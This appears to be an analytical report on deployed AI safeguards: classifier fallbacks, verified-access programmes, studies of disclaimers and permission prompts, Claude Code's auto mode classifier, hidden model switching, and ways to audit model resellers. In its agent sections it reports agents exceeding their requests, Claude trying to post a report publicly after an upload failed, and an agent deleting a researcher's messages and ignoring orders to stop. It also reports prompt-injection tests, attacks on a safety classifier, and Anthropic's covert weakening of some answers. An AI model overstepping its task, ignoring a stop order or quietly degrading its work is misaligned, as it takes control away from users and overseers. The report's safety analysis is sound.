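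Some legitimate requests still trigger a fallback by design. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain restricted, and Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Vaccine researchers, for example, may need to grow the pathogen their vaccine targets. Anthropic counts a flag on such a request as correct because the content is dual-use, even if the sender is harmless. Researchers can therefore face frequent interruptions even if the false positive rate is low by Anthropic's definition.

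Anthropic's billing rules suggest that its cybersecurity flags are less reliable than its flags for some other categories, such as biology. In those categories, it charges for requests that its classifiers block before the model writes anything, because false positives are rarest there. It doesn't charge for blocked cybersecurity requests.

### Access for verified professionals

False positives are unlikely to affect all users equally. Suppose that biologists in the illustration send 20,000 of the million requests and receive 4,000 of the 5,000 wrong flags. One in five of their requests is wrongly flagged, compared with about one in 1,000 for everyone else. A better classifier could reduce this gap, but even a very good one can't always infer a person's purpose from their words. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities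 in my code", which could come from a programmer fixing the software or someone planning to attack it.

OpenAI and Anthropic relax some restrictions for people whose identity or work they have checked. When OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.3-Codex, ordinary users could use the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities, but frequent users of those abilities had to verify their identity to keep access.

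The programme now has separate levels. Approval for Daybreak Blue covers only a particular person or service, model and product, and Daybreak Red requires another approval. Individual Daybreak Blue members must also protect their accounts with a physical security key, and OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* warns that they can lose access if they remove the key. This requirement makes sense because a stolen account would give an attacker the same permissions as its owner. In the life sciences, OpenAI restricts its GPT-Rosalind model to approved users, and in October it invited American university labs to apply for a free plan that can include the model (OpenAI, October 2026).

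Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program accepts applications from people doing legitimate defensive work, but it didn't cover Opus 5.5 when Anthropic wrote its help page. Members who wanted fewer restrictions had to use Opus 5 or an older model. The Life Sciences Verification Program is for organisations, so an independent researcher or a student working alone may not qualify. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that the company also offers Mythos 5, which has the same capabilities as Fable 5, to approved customers through Project Glasswing.

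A deployer can't always pass these permissions on to its customers. In workspaces managed by an organisation, OpenAI limits Trusted Access to approved internal users and tasks. A security company could therefore use the less restricted model for its own investigations, but its approval wouldn't cover clients who use its chatbot.

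## Do prompts to check or approve make AI use safer?

When neither the default model nor the router prevents a bad answer or a risky action, the user is often the last safeguard. Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes, and some designs mark the parts of an answer the model is unsure about. Others hold back the answer until the user has thought about the question, and AI agents prompt the user for approval before they act. These measures all depend on people noticing problems, and experiments suggest that people often fail to notice them.

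### Thinking before seeing the answer

Before ChatGPT, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested *cognitive forcing*, a technique borrowed from medicine, where a checklist or a pause interrupts a doctor's quick judgement and encourages a more careful one. The 199 participants saw photos of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient three quarters of the time.

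Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own choice (which they could then revise), wait 30 seconds, or click a button. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion at once identified the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those who faced one of these forcing steps and 49% for people working without AI. The forcing steps therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

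Across all the questions, however, forcing steps made no real difference. Accuracy was 57% with a forcing step, 56% with an immediate suggestion and 42% without AI. Roughly estimated from these averages, people with a forcing step did about five points worse when the AI was right. That loss matters more with more accurate models. If the AI were wrong on one question in 20 and both effects stayed the same size, a forcing step would add about one point to overall accuracy through the questions the AI got wrong and take away nearly five through those it got right. Forcing steps make most sense where errors are common or a single error could do serious harm.

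Participants also rated the versions with a forcing step as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. The benefit depended on the person. When the AI was wrong and participants had to identify both the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement, forcing raised accuracy from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others, accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

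In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested similar steps by having 24 people do short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and six modified ones. One made users draft their own reply before the model answered, and another hid the answer again after 15 seconds. All six increased the workload and the time each task took, but they also gave people a stronger sense that the text was their own. The extra effort helped when it went into the writing but got in the way when it went into satisfying the interface. Chen and Gero were studying involvement, so their results don't show whether people caught more mistakes.

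### The notice that AI can make mistakes

A standing disclaimer is one line of text, so it takes almost no effort to read. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested one on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three written cases, each of which fitted two diagnoses. Whichever diagnosis a student chose, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Some students, selected at random, also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

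Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The odds ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59), so the trial could have missed a fairly large effect in either direction. The students also distrusted the advice from the start, so the warning could do little to make them more cautious. A patient who believes whatever a chatbot tells them might react differently.

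Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found more benefit. They gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photos of jars. Participants answered alone, read randomly assigned good or bad advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Some of the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. In other versions, the researchers highlighted the words the model was least sure of or left out the final answer so that people had to work it out. The table gives the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer.

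| Form of the advice | Followed good advice | Resisted bad advice | Reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

The reliance ratio is the share of people who followed good advice divided by the share who followed bad advice. For the disclaimer, that is 0.71 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 1.6. A ratio of 1 means people followed good and bad advice equally often. Only the disclaimer improved the ratio by a statistically significant amount. Highlighting and withholding the answer both made people resist more bad advice, but also seemed to make them reject more good advice.

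The disclaimer took hardly any extra time, while leaving out the answer nearly doubled the relative time people spent on the advice about the jars. But the disclaimer didn't improve the reliance ratio for the jars or significantly raise the accuracy of people's final answers on either task. Participants saw it only four times, and Bo and colleagues expect that people would learn to ignore it with longer use.

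According to *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people familiar with AI products may treat repeated warnings as background text. Some respondents took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence in the information.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it covers. More specific information seems to work better, although few studies have tested it. In one experiment the review cites, people caught more errors in three tasks after reading a description of where the AI tended to fail. A warning that a chatbot often gets children's medicine doses wrong would therefore probably help a parent more than a warning that it can make mistakes.

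### Warnings on doubtful answers

A warning that appears only on doubtful answers should be harder to ignore, but it depends on how well the model identifies those answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people were given eight hard medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants saw either no uncertainty score or one for the whole answer, each step of the reasoning, or each word. They could follow links or search the web before deciding.

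None of the scores improved accuracy, which was 66% without them and between 62% and 65% with them. Colouring uncertain words red raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Perhaps people read the uncoloured words as confirmed, although the experiment didn't test this. When each reasoning step had a score, people clicked a link on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They seem to have relied on the scores instead of looking the answer up.

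The scores had no significant effect on how long people took, so their main drawback was that people checked less. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that language models are often overconfident when they are wrong, in which case a low uncertainty score reassures people about a wrong answer. In the meal experiment, too, a note that appeared only when the AI's confidence was low worked no better than an explanation alone.

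Making answers easier to check seems more useful. In the studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. A link to the official leaflet may help someone asking about two medicines more than a confidence score would.

### Break reminders in long chats

A break reminder interrupts a long conversation to suggest a pause. The evidence for these reminders is indirect. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), people who spent more time each day with a chatbot ended the study lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, even after adjusting for their initial loneliness and dependence. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not the time spent, so growing loneliness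 could have led to longer chats instead of resulting from them.

The nearest comparison is with other apps. Chen and Gero summarise research in which measures such as time limits, lockouts and goal reminders reduced distraction and mindless scrolling but caused some annoyance. A reminder is much weaker than a lockout because users can dismiss it with one tap. Someone in the middle of an intense conversation with a chatbot may be especially likely to do so.

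### Asking permission for every action

With agents, the user has to judge an action before it happens. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 Americans who didn't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks participants had set. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what those tasks required. The table compares three ways of deciding what the assistant could do.

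| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of prompts | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approved or refused every action | 59.6% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| An AI model allowed some actions and asked about the rest | 53.9% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| The user set rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The rules did worst because most of them deferred the decision to a later prompt. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and they chose "ask" 81% of the time. When the assistant then asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions.

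The version with the AI model is a fairly direct test of fewer, better-placed prompts. The model triggered prompts for all seven unrequested actions and removed eight prompts about necessary ones. People spent longer on each remaining prompt, about 12 seconds instead of eight, but they blocked no more of the unrequested actions. An 11-minute session may be too short for the benefit to appear, because people don't have time to grow tired of the prompts. Participants may also have welcomed some of the unrequested actions. Of those who approved every action themselves, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which does not seem like a safety failure.

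For programmers, the prompts can be harder to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, usually because it showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain any code.

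Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time. A company that treats repeated approval as a sign of trust could therefore give an agent more freedom than its users want.

### Claude Code replaces its permission prompts

Claude Code used to require approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users approved 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which warns that constant clicking leads to approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a figure of 97%.

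Many people no longer saw the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had also written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

*Auto mode* in Claude Code replaces most permission prompts with a safety classifier. Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. A fast first stage screens riskier actions, and a second stage reasons about the ones it flags. The classifier reads the user's messages and Claude's commands but not Claude's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't affect its decision. When it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

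Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans from 14 August 2026. In October it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team. Enterprise and API customers had to opt in at first, but Anthropic planned to change their default too. Most Claude Code users kept the lower reasoning effort that Anthropic had set in March, so many will probably keep auto mode as well.

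The main evidence for the change is a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

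| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this study, people rarely caught what the classifier missed, which weakens one argument for keeping human review. Using both the classifier and human review would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so a command that got past the classifier was, if anything, more likely to get past a person too.

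### How well does the study support the change?

The study is more informative than the 97% approval rate, which alone is little evidence of how carefully users review requests. If five of 1,000 requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.5% of the requests. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for routine commands, but argues that users must be reading Claude's plans more carefully than its permission requests because they reject 39% of the plans and only 3% of the requests. That may be true, although people also reject plans because they prefer a different approach.

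The study avoids this problem because every tester saw a dangerous command. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files, which may have made them less careful than usual. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. The first effect could easily be larger, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often programmers would protect their own company's database.

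Fatigue seems to explain only part of the failure. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline fits approval fatigue, but they let most of the commands through even early on. If they didn't understand what they were approving, reducing the number of prompts wouldn't be enough to solve the problem. Yan's participants blocked far more unrequested actions after reading plain-language descriptions. The two studies differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison, but Yan's result is a reason to test clearer prompts as well as fewer prompts.

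The kind of danger matters too. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the company's employees had asked for, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, an instruction to tidy up proposed changes doesn't give permission to overwrite the shared history of the code.

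People have an advantage in such cases because they know what they meant. The controlled study couldn't measure this advantage because the testers were following somebody else's instructions. Human and automated review may therefore still fail on different cases in real work, even though their failures overlapped on the study's commands.

Anthropic didn't publish a false positive rate for the study either, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. In an earlier test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' own work, the full system blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, but the company has changed the classifier since then. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic examples, Anthropic strengthened it, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

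Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Auto mode lets Claude work longer without interruption, and business customers who adopted it completed about 25% more sets of code changes. This doesn't make the study wrong, but Anthropic designed the test, trained the classifier and sells the product, so an independent replication would strengthen the evidence considerably.

The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode then, and early users of auto mode, a new safety feature, may have differed from other users in their projects or their caution. The comparison also relies on an AI model's grading of the harm.

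Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run a separate test of prompt injection, which tried 72 attacks ten times each. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without permission prompts or auto mode, so most of the resistance came from the models. Automated review made a clearer difference in OpenAI's Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 6% with review, although OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

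How much safety the new default adds also depends on whom it reaches. Anthropic left fixed defaults in place and planned at most a one-time invitation for people who had already chosen another mode. A programmer who had set Claude Code to skip all prompts could continue without any review. The change applied automatically to people who had never set a mode, many of whom were still receiving prompts. Those people lost whatever protection their own checking gave them, but some gained a new check because auto mode ignores their broadest "always allow" rules.

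Auto mode is very probably safer than the old default for obviously dangerous commands and users who click without reading. It is also much safer than no review. The evidence doesn't cover users who read each request carefully, and Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for them. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

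### Fewer prompts, in better places

A classifier could make human review more useful by reducing the number of actions people have to check. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and five are dangerous, a classifier with the error rates from Anthropic's tests would flag four or five of the dangerous ones and about four harmless ones. The user would review eight or nine actions instead of 1,000, and about half of them would be dangerous. The rates come from different tests, so this is only a rough illustration.

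The gain could disappear if the user approves the flagged actions out of habit. In Yan's study, the AI model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but people still approved 46% of them. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven, along with three of the 11 necessary actions. Auto mode blocks first, then lets Claude find another way or ask the user. For a few actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, approval isn't enough. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, so blocking these actions doesn't depend on the user being alert when a prompt appears.

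Some prompts are unnecessary because the action can't do much damage. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic found that approving actions automatically inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. The protection depends on correct setup, and many tasks need access to files or networks outside the sandbox.

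Users can also approve a plan instead of each step, and Claude Code's users do seem willing to reject plans. But a plan can't list every command in advance. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that agents did more than they were asked to, while staying within their permissions. Agents also tend to try another way to do a task after a refusal, and that way may be worse. In one incident at Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public website. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

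The prompts that remain should describe what an action will do and whether the user can undo it. For example, ChatGPT asks users to approve a message's text and recipients before sending it. This is a good prompt because anyone can understand it and nobody can reliably take back a sent message. Most people can judge little from a prompt that shows only a line of code.

Experienced users may also supervise differently. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users more often turned on automatic approval but also interrupted the agent more often. Watching and interrupting works when the user can reverse what the agent has already done. Yan describes an agent that started deleting messages from a safety researcher's inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting, and it didn't stop when she told it to.

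## Who answers for a switch the user cannot see?

Users cannot object to a model change they don't know about, whereas a permission prompt gives them a chance to refuse. In three episodes between September 2025 and June 2026, users of ChatGPT, Codex and Claude learned that their provider could replace or weaken the answers they received without telling them. Each time, the provider had already published a general description of the practice but did not notify users when it affected them.

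### ChatGPT moves subscribers to another model

On 27 September 2025, users found from ChatGPT's technical data that an undocumented model called "gpt-5-chat-safety" was answering some of their messages. OpenAI had announced its routing of sensitive conversations less than four weeks earlier. The app showed no notice of the switch, and OpenAI's statement the next day left it to users to ask which model was active.

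Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that many paying users were angry that OpenAI was overriding their chosen model and that they couldn't turn this off. One called the model picker "basically UI theater". The Decoder reported that users had also identified a second hidden model, which seemed to handle requests about possibly illegal activity.

In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, one user, Lex (2025), examined 48 exchanges with a ChatGPT persona named Nexus to work out what triggered the switch. A plain request to distil the last reply stayed with GPT-5, but the same request preceded by "That's amazing, Nexus" went to the safety model. Lex concluded that the router reacted to affection as well as distress.

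The two messages are suggestive, but they came at different points in a conversation, so what came before them may have mattered. One person's 48 exchanges also can't show how often OpenAI rerouted harmless messages. Lex accuses OpenAI of breaking a promise to act only in cases of acute distress, but OpenAI had given distress only as an example of a sensitive conversation.

Naming the model on request is a weak form of notice, because the user has to suspect a switch before asking. The answer may also be wrong. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave several models a hidden instruction that they were Meta's LLaMA, and the models became much worse at identifying themselves. Even without such an instruction, models correctly answered questions about technical details such as their size less than 5% of the time. ChatGPT's answer is therefore dependable only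 if OpenAI's software gives the model the right name.

### Codex sends programmers to an older model

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. The Hacker News post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) describes how a subscriber noticed a week later that Codex had become much slower during the afternoon and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering.

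OpenAI built this rerouting for suspected cyber misuse, but a fault apparently flagged some people who had done nothing suspicious, and Codex did not yet notify them. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes the company's plan to add notifications throughout Codex, with a link to the page where people could verify their identity and regain access.

By the end of April, Codex had notices, and Vaughan advised programmers to report wrong flags with the "/feedback" command. The flags continued, and in July Vaughan (2026) listed complaints from people doing routine system administration, maintaining their own code or carrying out authorised security work. We can't calculate a false positive rate from these complaints, because programmers whom OpenAI never flagged had no reason to complain.

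### Claude Fable 5 weakens some of its answers

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. Willison (2026) quotes a paragraph about requests to help develop the most advanced language models, such as by building the systems used to train them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective in ways users could not see. The company could modify the prompt, steer the model's internal activity or make small adjustments to its trained parameters.

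Fable 5 wrote these answers itself, though some reports mistake them for fallbacks. Anthropic extended its visible fallbacks to AI development only after people complained.

Anthropic hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one to find ways around it. It had the safeguard in the first place because of a separate concern, expressed in its *System Card* (2026), about helping other developers build powerful systems without comparable protections.

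Goldman (2026) collected the objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, said it was appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while hampering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, worried about the effect on AI research into cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

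Howard's and Neyshabur's objections apply to any restriction, visible or not. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict this work but calls the secrecy a serious mistake. That seems right. A researcher whom the classifier flagged by mistake would have received deliberately worse help and might have blamed their own idea or code. They couldn't have reported a flag they didn't know about, so Anthropic would also have lost its best source of information about the classifier's errors.

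Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, who also reported that Anthropic expected making the safeguard visible to produce more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The company didn't say how many more. Some of the increase could be mistakes that would previously have affected users without their noticing.

Anthropic had estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share of those organisations' own traffic affected could be much larger. If they made up 0.1% of customers and sent 0.1% of all traffic, about 30% of their requests would be affected. They probably sent far more traffic than the average customer, and if they sent ten times as much, the share would be 3%. Either share would matter to a laboratory that relied on Claude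 every day.

### Menu labels that outlast the model

A company can also change the model behind a label without changing the label. The name of ChatGPT's "Latest" setting suggests that the model will change, but users have less reason to expect a change behind a label such as "Medium".

In *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, ShaggyBeats says a usage allowance was running out unusually fast, which is how they noticed that Medium now used GPT-5.6 Sol instead of GPT-5.5. Another forum member pointed out that OpenAI's Help Center listed the new model. ShaggyBeats had missed any announcement, and remarked that OpenAI's emails went to a promotions folder anyway.

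The new model was more capable, but it also used more of the user's allowance. A programmer who had checked their work with GPT-5.5 would have had to check it again. In another thread, *Why Is GPT-5.4 Mini Showing Up in My Codex Usage?*, a user who had selected only GPT-5.5 at High found that Codex was also using GPT-5.4. The smaller model may have handled only minor background tasks, but the user couldn't tell from the usage figures.

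### What hidden switches take away

The most direct loss from a hidden switch is informed consent. Someone who confides in GPT-4o might accept a different model for a painful message, or might prefer to stop and call a friend. Without a notice, OpenAI makes that decision for them. A general announcement weeks earlier does little for people who never read it, or who don't expect a cheerful message to trigger a switch.

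Hidden switches also make it hard to trace harm to its cause. Suppose ChatGPT gives somebody dangerous advice about two medicines, and their doctor reports it as a failure of the model shown in the picker. If another model wrote the answer, OpenAI could spend weeks testing the wrong one. With the original Fable 5 safeguard, someone at an AI laboratory who reported a bad answer would have named the right model but still been misled about the cause, because the model could have answered the same request well without the safeguard.

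Researchers face the same problem when they buy access through *shadow APIs*, unofficial services that resell well-known models, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 of these services used across 187 academic papers. On medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's API but about 37% through the three services they tested. A researcher who used one of those services could seriously underestimate Gemini.

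Fallbacks complicate independent testing even when the company discloses them. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because its classifiers blocked test questions or sent them to Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index and included Opus's answers in Fable's score.

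Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.2% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused. It scored 55.6% and ranked 94th when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Opus therefore supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score.

Both scores are correct. The higher one is closer to what a customer with fallbacks gets, while the lower one measures how often Fable itself gives a correct answer. To calculate both, testers have to know which model answered each question, and in Claude Code they had to look this up in a separate log because the answers didn't show it. Under the original hidden safeguard, testers could not have separated the answers by model, since every weakened answer would have come from Fable 5.

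### How outsiders detect a substitute

Asking a language model the same question many times shows how often it tends to give each answer. Suppose a model asked to pick a number from one to five picks three 70% of the time, and a cheaper model picks it 40% of the time. In 50 requests, the first model should pick three about 35 times, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 3.2. If a service that claims to sell the first model returns three only 20 times, the count is more than four standard deviations too low, and chance is a very unlikely explanation.

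A service that substitutes the cheaper model for only one request in ten is much harder to catch. The expected share of threes is then 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 40% = 67%, or 33.5 out of 50 rather than 35. Chance often produces a difference that small. The tester would need about 2,100 requests before the three-percentage-point gap equalled three standard deviations.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask five questions of this kind 50 times each. They compare the answers with those from a source known to serve the real model, then combine the five comparisons into one result. Across 240 pairings of 16 models, the test detected most of the complete substitutions. Each audit cost less than five cents on the models they priced. The test can also flag an honest service that has only changed its settings or added hidden instructions.

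*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed for partial substitution. The tester runs the claimed model on their own computer and measures how surprising each answer from the service is to that model:

z = (surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

The test adjusts for ordinary differences in the service's settings, then counts the answers that score above 3, which are unusual for the claimed model. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions, and it wrongly flagged services that used only the claimed model no more than 7% of the time.

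The test failed badly in one of the other three cases, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, running on the developer's own platform with default settings. It never detected a 10% substitution and caught a 25% substitution only 7% of the time. A user might want to detect exactly this kind of swap between neighbouring versions. The test also requires a downloadable copy of the claimed model, so it cannot be used on ChatGPT or Claude.

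Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, check a model's identity by asking it about obscure facts that models often get wrong. This works because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, while other models make different ones. The method detected all 155 substitutions that could have saved a reseller money or trouble, with no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models. It also flagged seven of 28 models sold through six resale platforms, and six of those seven were sold as Claude models.

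On seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, a test flagged the cheaper version on five and the more expensive version on one. That pattern fits cost-cutting, but Fang and colleagues say that a flag shows only that the answers are inconsistent with the real model's, and that finding the cause takes other evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of 24 models sold through shadow APIs failed an identity check, but they caution that the failure rate may differ elsewhere because they chose three popular services.

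A tester without a trusted copy can compare a service with its own past behaviour. Some APIs reveal *log probabilities*, which show the probability the model gave each possible next word. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 API endpoints every hour for over four months and recorded the log probabilities. They found 37 suspected changes that the providers had apparently not announced. None was among the 19 OpenAI endpoints, which is good evidence that those API models were stable, though it doesn't cover the ChatGPT app.

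Monitoring one model this way costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also needs log probabilities, which were available from only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access. When the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

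### Why these audits would miss the three episodes

Audits work best against resellers, because testers can compare what a reseller serves with the genuine model on the developer's own API. When the developer makes the switch, testers have no such reference. In the September episode, OpenAI was the only source of both the model subscribers selected and the one that replaced it.

The choice of questions is a bigger problem. A safety router acts on the content of a message, so a request to pick a number would never have triggered ChatGPT's switch or Fable 5's hidden safeguard. An auditor would have to send emotional messages or questions about training language models, then compare the answers with what the unrestricted model would have written. Fang and colleagues warn that content-based routing can also make estimates of the overall substitution rate meaningless.

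Dishonest services can also cheat on tests that check which model they are running. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises test questions and sends only those to the advertised model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites research in which a weaker model learned to imitate the fingerprint of a stronger one.

Cai and colleagues suggest using *trusted execution environments*, protected areas of a computer chip that can prove which software is running. Their proof would be stronger evidence than any comparison of answers, but providers would have to adopt the technology. The proof would also have to cover the software around the model, or a company could still rewrite prompts before the verified model received them.

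### Which disclosures would have helped

The table applies seven possible remedies to the three episodes.

| Remedy | ChatGPT, September 2025 | Codex, February 2026 | Fable 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model label on each answer | Reveals the switch | Reveals the switch | No help, because "Fable 5" would be accurate |
| Technical log | Revealed the switch to expert users | Revealed the switch to expert users | Helps only if it records the safeguard |
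| Reason code | Separates distress from suspected illegality | Shows a cybersecurity flag | Reveals that a safeguard acted |
| Advance notice of a change | OpenAI gave one, but many users missed it | Explains the policy, not a wrong flag | Anthropic gave one in the system card |
| Appeal | Lets users report harmless messages | Restores access after a mistake | Impossible until users know about the flag |
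| Published routing statistics | Show how often the router acts | Could expose a sudden rise in flags | The 0.03% average hid the concentration |
| Assessor inside the company | Can test the router on harmless messages | Can check a sample of flags | Can compare answers with and without the safeguard |

Labeling an answer with the model that produced it is the easiest remedy and would have addressed most of the complaints in the first two episodes. Claude's apps now add such a label after a fallback. But when a company changes an answer for safety, it should also give a reason. Anthropic already returns a broad category to developers when Fable 5's classifiers block a request through the API. A category such as "biology" is enough for an honest user to rephrase or appeal, and it helps an attacker less than the exact phrase that triggered the classifier would.

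The best argument for secrecy is that an attacker learns something even from a broad category. An attacker could send hundreds of variations and keep the ones that get through. However, the company can respond by limiting accounts that trigger many flags, as OpenAI already does. Secrecy also protects less than it seems to, because a capable AI laboratory could notice weak answers by comparing Fable 5 with other models, while an individual researcher probably couldn't.

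Logs are more useful to deployers than to ordinary users. A pharmacy chain could save the exact model version, effort level and any fallback with each answer, and look them up if a customer came to harm. For members of the public, a log they can see only by typing a command is barely a disclosure. The Codex subscriber found the switch in February only because they knew where to look.

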